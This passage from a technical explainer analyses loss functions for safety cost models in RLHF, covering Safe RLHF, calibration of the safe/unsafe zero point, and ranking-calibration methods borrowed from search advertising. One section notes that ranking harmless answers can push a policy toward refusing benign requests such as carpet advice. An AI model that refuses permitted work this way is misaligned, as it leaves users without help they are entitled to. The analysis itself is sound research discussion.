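The dataset also has an unusually explicit boundary between safe and unsafe. Its safety ratings run from −3 to 3, where 0 means a neutral balance between safety and harm, and any rating of 0 or above counts as safe. A basic refusal gets 0 or 1, and a refusal that also warns or advises the user gets 2 or 3. The classification term doesn't use these distances from the boundary. It trains the model to give responses rated 0 and 3 alike a cost well below zero, even though raters put the response rated 0 on the boundary.

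The "raters" appear to have been GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Ji and colleagues cite earlier work in which it matched human annotators. If GPT-4o did supply the ratings, the 89.7 per cent figure measures agreement with another language model's judgment of safety, and errors that both models make would not lower it.

### Correct and incorrect reasoning

A combined loss can be used for any quality that has yes-or-no labels. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, used one for correctness when they trained Eurus-RM-7B, a reward model for mathematics, coding and logic. Their dataset, UltraInteract, pairs a correct attempt at a problem with an incorrect one, and known solutions settle which is which. If $y_c$ is the correct attempt and $y_r$ the incorrect one, the loss for each pair is

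$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) - \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

This is the Safe RLHF loss with the signs reversed, so correct attempts should score above zero. But here every pair has one correct and one incorrect attempt, so the ranking and absolute terms never conflict.

The idea came from an experiment on a different kind of training, in which Yuan and colleagues tuned language models with three preference-learning methods. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses only the difference between two responses. DPO lowered the implied reward of correct answers as well as incorrect ones, and the tuned model's average score across 12 benchmarks fell from 46.5 to 44.5. The other two methods kept the reward of correct answers positive and raised the average to 48.8 and 48.1. The researchers concluded that absolute rewards matter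 more in reasoning than in ordinary conversation, because a mathematics problem has fewer good answers than a question about values can have. The evidence is limited, since they compared only three methods, which also differ in other ways.

The team removed each part of the reward model's loss in turn. These are accuracies on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better.

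| Training loss | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking and absolute terms | 96.5% | 65.3% | 80.7% | 87.0% | 82.4% |
| No absolute terms | 96.4% | 59.9% | 79.5% | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| No ranking term | 96.8% | 58.5% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 80.8% |

With the absolute terms, accuracy on reasoning rose by 9.5 points, while Llama 2's overall ranking accuracy rose by 0.8 points. But on AutoJ, a benchmark that compares reward models with human judgments, the full loss scored 64.5 per cent overall, slightly below the versions without the absolute terms (65.0) and without the ranking term (65.6).

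All these tests measure whether the model picks the better of two responses, so a correctly placed zero could not have improved the results directly. The absolute terms must have changed what the network learned about responses. They may have helped simply by giving the UltraInteract reasoning pairs more weight in training. Each of those pairs had three loss terms, while the 340,000 general pairs and 3,000 safety pairs had only the ranking loss. Multiplying the ranking loss on reasoning pairs by three would show how much of the gain came from the extra weight, but Yuan and colleagues do not report such a run.

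They also do not report how many correct attempts scored above zero. Even if nearly all did, the probabilities might not carry over to ordinary use, because exactly half the attempts in the training pairs were correct. An attempt whose features are equally common among correct and incorrect answers should get a score of zero, or a 50 per cent chance of being correct. But if only one in ten of a language model's attempts at a set of hard problems is correct, the real chance for such an attempt is 10 per cent. The zero point also has no defined meaning for chat or safety responses, which had no absolute labels.

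Absolute ratings can improve ranking even when they cannot affect the ranking score's zero point. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network with two output layers. The first produces a single score and learns from comparisons. The second predicts numerical ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and it learns from the squared error between its predictions and the actual ratings. This squared-error loss does not involve the first layer's weights.

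Zhang and colleagues optimised a small language model's responses against the first layer's score, using prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. A larger reward model, used in place of human judgment, scored the results higher than those from a model trained on comparisons alone. The ratings helped by improving the features that both layers share. But adding a constant to the first layer's score would not change the total training loss, so better ranking after adding absolute labels is weak evidence that a reward model's zero point is correct.

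### One response under two sets of rules

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Johns Hopkins University and Meta, combines the two kinds of loss in another way. The model takes the safety rules as ordinary text in its input. A developer who wants to allow political debate, for instance, can edit the rules without retraining, which is not possible with a fixed cost model.

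The model reads the rules, the conversation and the response, then assigns probabilities to the words "safe" and "unsafe", so it has no special output layer. Let $u(x,y,p)$ be the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "unsafe" to the probability of "safe" under rules $p$. A value of zero means that the two words are equally likely. The classification term raises the probability of the correct word. If the two words take up nearly all the probability, the term is nearly equal to the logistic loss on $u$.

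The ranking term compares one response under two versions of the rules:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(u(x,y,p_{\text{strict}}) - u(x,y,p_{\text{lenient}}) - m\big)\big]$$

Here the margin $m$ pushes the two scores further apart. The paper's formula swaps "safe" and "unsafe", presumably by mistake, since that would teach the model that stricter rules make a response safer.

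Because the response is the same on both sides, this ranking term leaves even more undetermined than an ordinary comparison does. Any function of the prompt and the response could be added to $u$ and would cancel out. The term alone therefore cannot determine which of two responses to the same prompt is more harmful or where zero belongs, so both have to come from the labels.

To create the pairs of rules, Jiang and colleagues had a language model divide each category of harm into narrower types, such as severed body parts under violence, and order them by severity. The model then wrote versions of the rule that banned more or fewer of these types. The researchers kept a pair only if they were confident, based on a safety classifier, that the stricter version caught more than 95 per cent of what the looser one caught. They checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and found that 85 were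 in the intended order, so some of the training comparisons were probably backwards.

This team measured calibration in the usual sense, and the error increased when they removed the pairs of stricter and looser rules. This is surprising because those pairs feed the ranking term, and one might expect calibration to depend only on the labels. The ranking term can also distort scores. For example, instructions for making a bomb are plainly unsafe under either version of a violence rule, but the ranking term still pushes the two scores apart. The benefit of training on many intermediate degrees of strictness seems to have outweighed that distortion. However, the comparison tests the added data along with the loss, so it doesn't show that a ranking term would improve calibration if the examples stayed the same.

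### Zero points without labels

Some developers add terms that control the size or level of scores without using absolute labels, partly for stability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) examines training on graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "much better", where the model learns thresholds between the grades along with the scores. Without a penalty, scores and thresholds can grow together and push the loss ever closer to its minimum. In the experiments, the scores of preferred and rejected responses kept moving apart without a penalty but stayed bounded with a penalty weight of 0.1 or 1.

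*InternLM2*, a Chinese open language model, used a barrier to keep scores between −5 and 5. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), the aim was to make the scores stable and consistent across training runs. For a score $r$ the penalty is

$$L_{\text{penalty}} = -\big(\log(r+5) + \log(5-r)\big)$$

The barrier is lowest at a score of zero and rises without limit as the score approaches −5 or 5. Its gradient, before multiplying by the penalty's weight, is $2r/(25-r^2)$, which is 0.08 at a score of 1, 0.89 at 4 and 9.9 at 4.9. The barrier therefore has little effect on scores near zero. Like the squared-score penalty on Safe RLHF's helpfulness model, it favours scores centred on zero. A score of 4 may then mean roughly the same thing in two versions of the reward model, but nothing in the loss links the score to whether a response is acceptable.

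Another penalty centres each pair directly. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses it in a reward model for mathematical reasoning:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) + \lambda\,\big(r(y_w) + r(y_l)\big)^2$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. The second term is zero when the two scores are equal and opposite, so the preferred response scores above zero and the other below it, however good or bad they both are. In the carpet and toxic gas example, where each pair of answers has a gap of 1, the loss is lowest when the more harmful answer to each prompt scores 0.5 and the less harmful one scores −0.5. The carpet advice without the patch test would then count as harmful, and the gas recipe that only names the ingredients would count as safe.

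*BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tried the same penalty with weights up to 0.1 and left it out of its default recipe. Accuracy on pairs would not show whether the penalty improved the placement of zero, because it depends only on which response scores higher.

Centring can still produce a meaningful zero if every pair contains one acceptable response and one unacceptable one. If a mathematics dataset always pairs a correct solution with a faulty one, as UltraInteract does, centring will tend to put correct solutions above zero and faulty ones below. The zero's meaning then comes from how the researchers chose the pairs. Adding pairs of two correct solutions would remove that meaning, because the penalty would push one correct solution in each new pair below zero.

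## When the two losses agree and when they conflict

Most pairs in Safe RLHF's data contain two safe responses or two unsafe ones, so the ranking and classification terms often push a score in opposite directions. This is harmless if the two terms balance at scores that keep both losses low, which depends on how raters' safety labels relate to their comparisons.

### The condition for agreement

Suppose that many raters judge two responses, $a$ and $b$, to the same prompt. Let $q_a$ and $q_b$ be the shares who label each response unsafe, and let $p$ be the share who call $a$ the more harmful one. Averaged over the raters, the classification term for $a$ is

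$$-q_a \log \sigma(C_a) - (1-q_a)\log \sigma(-C_a)$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(C_a) - q_a$, so the term is lowest where $\sigma(C_a) = q_a$. Solving for the cost gives $C_a = \text{logit}(q_a)$, where $\text{logit}(q) = \log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. In the same way, the term for $b$ is lowest at $C_b = \text{logit}(q_b)$. The ranking loss depends only on the gap between the costs and is lowest at $C_a - C_b = \text{logit}(p)$. One pair of costs can therefore minimise both losses only if

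$$\text{logit}(p) = \text{logit}(q_a) - \text{logit}(q_b)$$

The two losses agree, for instance, if 60 per cent of raters label $a$ unsafe, 40 per cent label $b$ unsafe, and 69 per cent call $a$ more harmful than $b$. If the last percentage is higher or lower while the other two stay the same, the losses conflict.

Suppose a rater compares two responses by labelling each one independently, with the usual randomness, and repeats this until the two labels differ. If the probabilities of an unsafe label are $q_a = 0.40$ and $q_b = 0.30$, only $a$ is labelled unsafe with probability $0.40 \times 0.70 = 0.28$, and only $b$ with probability $0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.18$. When the labels differ, $a$ is therefore the unsafe one in $0.28/0.46$, or 61 per cent, of cases. The condition gives the same figure. Real raters see both responses side by side and may well notice a difference they would miss when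 labelling each separately.

The condition restates Safe RLHF's virtual-response assumption, that raters label a response as if comparing it with one fixed boundary response, with the same noise as in ordinary comparisons. More generally, Pukdee and colleagues prove that comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number $h$ such that the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their numbers. If the virtual response is one more item with $h = 1$, the labels require $h(a) = q_a/(1-q_a)$ and $h(b) = q_b/(1-q_b)$, so the odds that raters call $a$ more harmful than $b$ must be $h(a)/h(b)$. Comparisons among real responses can therefore fit the model perfectly and still be inconsistent with the labels.

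When no scores fit all the data, training produces a compromise. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss then gives the model whose choice probabilities are closest to the raters' own, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Closeness here means low Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In a combined loss, each label is one of these comparisons, so the compromise depends on how many times labels and rankings each appear in the formula.

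### A response that most raters accept

Suppose a user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking. Answer $b$ suggests a device that responds to each bark with an unpleasant high-pitched sound. Answer $a$ suggests the same device but tells the user to leave it on all night. Some raters consider the device cruel and others don't, so 40 per cent label $a$ unsafe and 30 per cent label $b$ unsafe. But 95 per cent agree that $a$ is worse.

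The labels imply a figure of 61 per cent. On their own they would give costs of −0.41 and −0.85, a gap of 0.44, while the ranking loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94. Setting the derivatives of the combined loss to zero gives

$$\sigma(C_a) - q_a \;=\; q_b - \sigma(C_b) \;=\; p - \sigma(C_a - C_b)$$

The solution is $C_a \approx +0.08$ and $C_b \approx -1.51$, so the cost model classifies $a$ as unsafe, although 60 per cent of raters called it safe. The predicted probability of "unsafe" is too high for $a$ (0.52) and too low for $b$ (0.18), and the predicted probability that $a$ is worse is also too low (0.83). Each of the three probabilities is off by 0.12, so the combined loss spreads the misfit evenly.

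Multiplying the label terms by a coefficient $k$, as Safe RLHF-V does, changes the compromise:

| Label weight $k$ | $a$ unsafe | $b$ unsafe | $a$ worse than $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| 1 (Safe RLHF) | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Raters' actual shares | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

When $k$ is above 1.5, the score of answer $a$ returns to the safe side of zero. But no value of $k$ reproduces all the raters' shares, because there are three shares and the model has only two scores to match them.

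For a single pair and $k = 1$, the same equations imply that the cost of $a$ is positive exactly when $2q_a + q_b + p > 2$. In the example, the sum is 2.05. If $b$ is no more objectionable than $a$, a single comparison can make the cost of $a$ positive only when more than a third of raters label $a$ unsafe.

The opposite error matters more for safety. If 70 per cent of raters reject $a$, 60 per cent reject $b$ and 95 per cent call $a$ worse, then $b$ gets a cost of −0.08. The model classifies $b$ as safe even though most raters reject it, because the comparison with $a$ lowers its cost.

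Such conflicts are likely when raters agree about the order of harms but differ in how strict they are. In the dog example, perhaps 30 per cent of raters would reject both answers, 10 per cent would reject only $a$, and 60 per cent would accept both. All of them could still agree that $a$ is worse. These raters use different boundaries, so no single virtual response can represent them all.

The ranking loss can also make the gap between the two costs too small. If 90 per cent of raters label $a$ unsafe and 20 per cent label $b$ unsafe, the condition requires 97 per cent to call $a$ worse. If hurried or confused raters do so only 80 per cent of the time, the ranking loss narrows the gap, and the predicted probabilities of "unsafe" become 0.80 and 0.30. Both costs still have the right sign, but the model is underconfident. In BeaverTails, raters agreed less on rankings than on labels, which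 hints that this may happen.

Most datasets record one safe-or-unsafe verdict per response instead of the shares in these examples. The two losses can still conflict, because a network that gives similar responses similar scores in effect averages their verdicts.

### Correct on average, wrong one by one

In the dog example, the two predictions are wrong but add up to 0.70, the same as the raters' shares. This follows from the fact that the ranking loss ignores a common shift. Add a constant $t$ to every score in the training data, and let $u_i$ be 1 if label $i$ is "unsafe" and 0 if it is "safe". Only the classification term changes, and the derivative of its total with respect to $t$ is

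$$\sum_i \big(\sigma(C_i + t) - u_i\big)$$

If the network has a free bias, a constant that training can adjust without changing anything else, this sum must be zero at the optimum, so the model is mean-calibrated on its training data. This holds for any weight on the ranking loss and however much the two losses conflict, as long as the classification loss has some weight.

Safe RLHF counts labels repeatedly, which affects the average. A prompt with six responses has five times the influence of a prompt with three, so a plain average over responses can still be wrong.

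The same argument applies to any adjustment that shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount. A network with a separate free bias for each topic would be mean-calibrated within each topic. With one bias for the whole dataset, predictions can be too high for medical questions and too low for questions about weapons, because these errors can cancel in the overall average.

Mean calibration also does not ensure that zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones. If a dataset consisted entirely of pairs like the two dog answers, the average prediction would be 0.35, equal to the share of unsafe labels. Yet the cost model would classify half of the responses as unsafe, although a majority of raters accepted each one.

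The squared-score penalty removes even the guarantee about the average, because shifting all the scores changes their squares. With penalty coefficient $\mu$, the condition at the optimum becomes

$$\text{average prediction} = \text{share labelled unsafe} - \mu \times \text{average score}$$

If most responses are safe, the average score is usually negative and the model overestimates the probability of harm. With the coefficient of 0.01 from Safe RLHF's third round, an average score of −3 would raise the average prediction at the optimum from 11 to 14 per cent. In the dog example, the two predictions would sum to 0.714 instead of 0.70. These errors are small, but they grow with the coefficient, and more data would not remove them.

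Real training runs may not reach the optimum. Two passes through the data may be too few, and Dai and colleagues also used weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at each step regardless of the labels. Their models may be close to mean-calibrated on the training data, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

### Do comparisons outnumber labels?

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* makes the stronger claim that the comparisons would outweigh the labels as the number of responses per prompt grows, because $K$ responses give $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons but only $K$ labels. The cost model would then give positive costs to responses that raters had labelled safe, merely because other responses were safer. The paper calls this a structural flaw and supports the claim with a toy example.

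The example has a very safe response $y_1$, with its cost fixed at −0.9, and a response $y_2$ that raters also label safe but consistently judge to be more harmful than $y_1$. For $N$ comparisons and $K$ labels, the part of the loss that depends on the cost of $y_2$ is

$$L(C_2) = -N\log\sigma(C_2 - C_1) - K\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

At the minimum, $K\sigma(C_2) = N\sigma(C_1 - C_2)$. With five responses, $K = 5$ and $N = 10$, so $C_2 \approx 0.12$, which *Certifiable Safe RLHF* rounds to 0.1. Because $C_2$ is positive, the safe response falls on the unsafe side of zero, as the paper claims.

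The arithmetic is right, but the formula is not the Safe RLHF loss. Safe RLHF counts a response's label again in every pair, so ten comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ would count the label of $y_2$ ten times:

$$L(C_2) = -N\log\sigma(C_2 - C_1) - N\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

Now $N$ cancels, and the minimum is at $C_2 = C_1/2 = -0.45$. The ranking loss raises the predicted chance that $y_2$ is unsafe to 39 per cent, despite its "safe" label, but the model still classifies it as safe however many comparisons the dataset contains.

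The toy example also treats all ten comparisons and all five labels as if they involved $y_2$. With five different safe responses, $y_2$ would be in four comparisons and have one label. The table shows how using these counts changes the result if $y_2$ is the most harmful of the five and the other four have costs fixed at −0.9.

| Way of counting | Ranking terms per label of $y_2$ | Cost of $y_2$ | Predicted chance of "unsafe" |
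|---|---|---|---|
| Toy example | 2 | 0.12 | 53% |
| Five responses, each label counted once | 4 | 0.70 | 67% |
| Five responses, Safe RLHF loss | 1 | −0.45 | 39% |

So the argument does apply to a developer who counts each label once, and more strongly than the toy example suggests. It also applies if the ranking loss is weighted more heavily. With the other costs at −0.9, the cost of $y_2$ becomes positive once the ranking terms outweigh its label terms by more than 1.73 to 1, which corresponds to a $k$ below 0.58 in Safe RLHF-V. But the ratio depends on the number of responses per prompt, so adding more prompts would not make the problem worse, contrary to the paper's claim that the problem grows with the dataset.

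Fixing the cost of $y_1$ is also questionable. The paper assumes that −0.9 is a perfect estimate, which would mean that about 29 per cent of raters consider this "very safe" response unsafe. If all raters label both responses safe and training can move both scores freely, the combined loss keeps falling as both costs go down and the cost of $y_1$ drops further below the other. Neither cost ends up positive, even if each label counts only once. A cost could be positive early in training, or if the network cannot tell the responses apart well enough to move their scores independently.

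Disagreement among raters strengthens the argument, even under Safe RLHF's own count. If the cost of $y_1$ is held at −0.9 and everyone judges $y_2$ to be worse, the cost of $y_2$ becomes positive once more than 21 per cent of raters label it unsafe. This threshold is lower than the one-third limit for a single pair because the cost of $y_1$ cannot change to reduce the conflict.

How often this matters depends on how disagreement is spread across responses. The 81.68 per cent agreement on labels in BeaverTails could mean that raters split about 90 to 10 on every response, in which case few signs should change. It could also mean that they split 60 to 40 on 38 per cent of responses and agreed on the rest. Many responses would then be close enough to the boundary for rankings to move them across it. The overall agreement rate cannot distinguish these cases, but several labels for each response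 could.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives a second numerical example, in which a safe response has a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one a cost of 2.609. The order and both signs are correct, yet the paper reports a Safe RLHF loss of 12.212 and concludes that training would over-penalise safe responses. The paper labels the safe response $y_w$, but in Safe RLHF's harm data $y_w$ is the more harmful response. With the correct labelling, the ranking loss is 0.03 and the two label terms add 0.34 and 0.07, for a total of about 0.44. Even with the labelling reversed, the total would be about 3.96, so the published figure also contains another mistake. The example is therefore not evidence that the loss penalises a correct ordering.

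### The same conflict in search and advertising

Advertising systems faced this problem years before cost models existed. A search engine has to rank the best advertisement first, but it also needs an accurate probability of a click, because that determines what the advertiser pays. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Bai, Jagerman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of combining ranking with regression (predicting a label's value) to a 2010 method by David Sculley. It also cites a 2015 system for predicting clicks on advertisements in Twitter's timeline.

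Click prediction uses two losses that resemble those in a cost model. A logistic loss trains each score to predict a click, and a ranking loss compares the documents returned for the same query. The ranking loss is usually the softmax loss, which compares a whole list by turning the scores $s_i$ into shares $\exp(s_i)/\sum_j \exp(s_j)$. As with the Bradley-Terry loss, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

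*Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2022) found that this freedom causes problems even for developers who care only about order. Average scores drifted towards plus or minus infinity as training continued. On two public search datasets with relevance labels from 0 to 4, models trained with the softmax loss alone had typical errors of about 260 and 4,100. A penalty on the network's weights can limit the drift, but Yan and colleagues report that the penalty did not calibrate the scores by itself and could make the ranking worse.

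They tested three remedies, all of which use the labels during training:

- **A weighted sum** of the ranking and label losses on one score, as in Safe RLHF-V.
- **Two output layers** on a shared network. The label loss trains the layer that supplies the final scores, and the ranking loss trains a layer that the developer discards after training.
- **A virtual candidate** in every list, with its score fixed at zero and a label that the developer can tune.

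The virtual candidate works the same way as Safe RLHF's virtual response but was published 14 months earlier. Yan and colleagues show that adding it to a pairwise ranking loss gives the same kind of combined loss, but their experiments used the softmax version. If the virtual candidate's label is $y_0$, the softmax loss is lowest when $y_0\exp(s)$ equals a document's expected label, where $s$ is the document's score. A score of zero then means an expected label of $y_0$, so one loss sets both the order and the scale of the scores. But $y_0\exp(s)$ can exceed 1, so it is not always a valid probability.

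On Web30K, a public search dataset, the virtual candidate ranked results best of the methods tested. It scored 0.501, compared with 0.457 for the logistic loss alone, on a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant results near the top. But its expected calibration error was higher, at 0.160 compared with 0.114 for the logistic loss. The weighted sum nearly matched the best ranking score, at 0.497, and its calibration error fell between the other two, at 0.126.

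Yan and colleagues also tried the weighted sum on Google's search advertisements, training continuously on five months of clicks. Compared with the existing logistic model, it raised the area under the ROC curve within queries by 0.9 per cent and left the average predicted click rate unchanged. The softmax loss alone lowered the average prediction by 99.6 per cent and made the ranking 1.8 per cent worse. The team considered even a 0.5 per cent gain very significant for the business. The unchanged average is weak evidence of good calibration, because a model with a free bias should match the overall click rate under any mixture of the losses, even if its predictions for individual advertisements are wrong.

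Bai and colleagues examined that remaining conflict. If $P_i$ is the true click probability of document $i$, the logistic loss is lowest when the document's score $s_i$ equals $\text{logit}(P_i)$, while the softmax loss is lowest when each score equals $\log P_i$ plus a constant shared by all documents for the query. The losses therefore almost agree when clicks are rare but conflict severely when clicks are common. For two documents with click probabilities of 0.04 and 0.03, the loss-minimizing scores differ by 0.30 under the logistic loss and 0.29 under the softmax loss. For probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, the differences are 0.81 and 0.12.

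Their solution is to replace $\exp(s_i)$ in the softmax loss with $\sigma(s_i)$. The new ranking loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\sigma(s_i)}{\sum_j \sigma(s_j)} = \frac{P_i}{\sum_j P_j}$$

which is automatically true if every $\sigma(s_i)$ equals $P_i$. The same scores can now minimise both losses. The table gives their results on three public search datasets, with ranking quality first and expected calibration error second.

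| Training loss | Web30K | Yahoo | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic alone | 0.4626 / 0.1216 | 0.6852 / 0.1807 | 0.6560 / 0.0275 |
| Logistic plus softmax | 0.4665 / 0.1509 | 0.7008 / 0.1852 | 0.6861 / 0.0271 |
| Logistic plus compatible ranking loss | 0.4680 / 0.1275 | 0.7050 / 0.1550 | 0.6900 / 0.0242 |

The compatible loss beat the ordinary combination on both measures in all three datasets. The ordinary combination increased calibration error most on Web30K, where 49 per cent of labels were positive, and not at all on Istella, where under 4 per cent were. This only partly fits the theory, because the increase on Yahoo was small even though 78 per cent of its labels were positive. The comparison with the logistic loss alone is slightly uneven, because Bai and colleagues tuned that model for prediction accuracy and the others for ranking quality.

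They then tried both combinations on YouTube search. Both improved ranking by a similar amount, but they differed on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the model separates clicks from non-clicks. The ordinary combination lowered it by 0.37 per cent, while the compatible one raised it by 0.22 per cent. In a live test on millions of users, the compatible combination increased clicks from search by 0.66 per cent and reduced abandoned searches by 0.31 per cent, and YouTube adopted it.

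This remedy would not solve the problem for cost models, because it relies on training both losses on the same clicks. If clicks on two documents are independent, even the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss meets the compatibility condition on pairs of one clicked and one unclicked document. As in the earlier thought experiment, each item has its own label, and two items are compared only when their labels differ. Safety rankings, however, come from human judgments made separately from the labels. If 95 per cent of raters call one dog answer worse and the labels imply 61 per cent, changing the ranking loss cannot make the two figures agree.

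A more flexible model could represent both. It might multiply the gap between costs by a learned factor before predicting comparisons, so that comparisons could be more or less noisy than labels. The dog answers would need a factor of about 6.7, but the same factor would have to apply to all pairs. Two output layers would be even more flexible, because the ranking layer's scores would not have to match the label layer's, but they can perform worse. On Istella, with relevant-or-irrelevant labels, Yan and colleagues' network with two output layers ranked documents worse than their weighted sum of the two losses (0.662 compared with 0.686) and had a slightly higher calibration error.

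Some companies separate the two tasks further. *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker* (Hallman) describes an eBay system that feeds one model's predicted probability and another model's rank for each advertisement into a small logistic regression. It uses only the second model's ordering because that model's scores are "individually meaningless". In live use, the system raised click rates without reducing advertising revenue. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, in which the video platform Kuaishou adjusts its ranking model's predictions with a separate calibrator.

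## Classifiers alone, and ranking followed by calibration

A combined loss trains one score on both rankings and labels, so the two can conflict. A developer can avoid this by training the cost model on labels alone, or by training it on rankings and then calibrating its scores to the labels. A developer can also skip the cost model and use the labels to edit the pairs used to train the policy.

### Cost models trained only on labels

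To check their own design, Dai and colleagues trained a policy whose costs came from the logits of a safety classifier trained only on labels. Logits are the raw scores that the logistic function turns into probabilities. They used GPT-4 to judge whether this policy's responses were less harmful than those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model. The classifier improved harmlessness much less than the combined cost model did. They conclude that rankings give the policy a direction in which to improve, while labels help balance safety against helpfulness.

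It is unclear how strongly this supports the ranking term, because the paper shows the result only as a point on a plot and does not describe the classifier's training data or the size of its logits. If the logits were much smaller than the combined model's costs, they would have influenced the policy less, at least until training adjusted their weight. The test also favors a cost model trained on rankings. GPT-4 can call one of two safe responses less harmful, so a policy that keeps reducing harm after its responses are safe will win more comparisons. A count of unsafe responses might have shown a smaller difference.

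*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which argues that rankings can push safe responses to the unsafe side of the dividing line, reports the opposite result. To build its cost model, the researchers retrained the last six layers of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and added a new output layer. They used the ordinary logistic loss and 2,500 responses, each labeled safe or unsafe. The cost is the predicted probability that a response is unsafe, so the dividing line is 0.5 instead of 0. The researchers included many harmless responses that contain alarming words because they believed that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to keywords.

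The team then trained four policies, combining each cost model with each of two training objectives. Safe RLHF's objective adjusts the weight on cost during training. The new objective applies a fixed weight only when the average cost exceeds a limit. Human evaluators judged the policies' responses.

| Cost model | Policy objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted weight | 64.0% | 59.2% |
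| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Classifier | Adjusted weight | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Classifier | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Under Safe RLHF's objective, the classifier raised the share of safe responses by 11 points. This does not refute Dai and colleagues, because the two experiments differ in almost every other way. The classifier's labels follow a different rule, which treats any information that could assist misuse as unsafe, whatever the user intends. The evaluation prompts came from the same curated collection as most of the classifier's training data. The classifier also started from a model Meta had already trained for safety, while Safe RLHF's cost model started from plain LLaMA-7B. The best result in the table, 93.6 per cent, depends on the new policy objective as well as the classifier.

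A fair test would start both cost models from the same network, train them on the same responses and labels so that only the ranking term differed, and then train a policy against each. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* retrained its classifier on Safe RLHF's data, but tested only how well the retrained model classified responses.

At least one large developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has chosen labels alone for safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward models used to train a reasoning model. The company trained the safety reward model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe, and the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another DeepSeek model. The paper does not explain why the two models were trained differently or compare the designs. Other developers still use pairs for safety. For example, *Reinforcement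 Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a safety reward model trained on pairs that experts had annotated for safety violations.

DeepSeek's policy training did not depend on where the safety score's zero was. Its algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. Although the safety score came from a classifier, training used it only to compare responses to the same prompt.

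The rescaling can also magnify tiny differences. If half the responses in a group score 0.98 for safety and half score 0.99, and all other rewards are equal, the rescaled rewards are −1 and +1. Scores of 0.1 and 0.9 would give the same result. A classifier's small distinctions among safe responses can therefore influence the policy as much as the difference between safe and unsafe ones. This can happen even though no rater judged which safe response was better.

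### What rankings add when two responses share a label

Suppose every rater labels both toxic gas answers unsafe. The logistic loss pushes both costs up but doesn't train the classifier to give the answer with quantities a higher cost than the one without. A policy learns from differences between the rewards of the responses it samples. If it samples only these two answers and their costs are equal, the cost gives it no incentive to leave out the quantities, whereas a ranking of the two answers does. Such pairs may be common early in training, since both responses were unsafe in 44 per cent of the pairs in Safe RLHF's first round.

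Labels carry some information about severity when raters disagree. If 60 per cent of raters reject one response and 95 per cent reject another, the logistic loss is lowest at logits of 0.41 and 2.94. This doesn't help with responses that everyone rejects. A classifier may give two such responses different logits because one contains more of the features it associates with harm, but the difference doesn't necessarily match raters' views of severity.

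Converting the logits to probabilities then removes most of any difference between them. Logits of 4 and 6 become probabilities of 0.982 and 0.998. A policy trained on the probabilities, as in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, gets very little credit for making a plainly dangerous answer less dangerous. The paper acknowledges that its yes-or-no labels miss partial risks and degrees of severity.

Among safe responses, ranking information may hurt more than it helps. Refusing to give carpet advice can't damage a carpet, so raters who must choose the less harmful response may well choose the refusal. The cost model then gives the refusal a lower cost, and continuing to minimise cost pushes the policy towards refusing.

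Dropping the rankings would not fully solve this problem. A classifier might give the carpet advice a 3 per cent chance of being unsafe and the refusal a 0.1 per cent chance, or logits of −3.5 and −6.9, so minimising the logit would still favour the refusal. A more direct remedy is to stop rewarding lower costs once a response is safe enough, but this requires a trustworthy zero point. A developer could also apply the ranking term only to pairs that contain an unsafe response, which would keep the information about severity and discard the rankings of harmless answers.

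### Fitting the labels after the ranking

The two kinds of judgment can also train separate stages. A developer first trains a harm score $s$ on comparisons, then freezes the network and uses labelled responses to turn the score into a probability. Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, does this with two numbers:

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid s) = \sigma(a s + b)$$

The developer chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the logistic loss on the labels. The boundary between safe and unsafe then lies at $s = -b/a$, and $a$ stretches or compresses the scale. As long as $a$ is positive, the order of the responses does not change.

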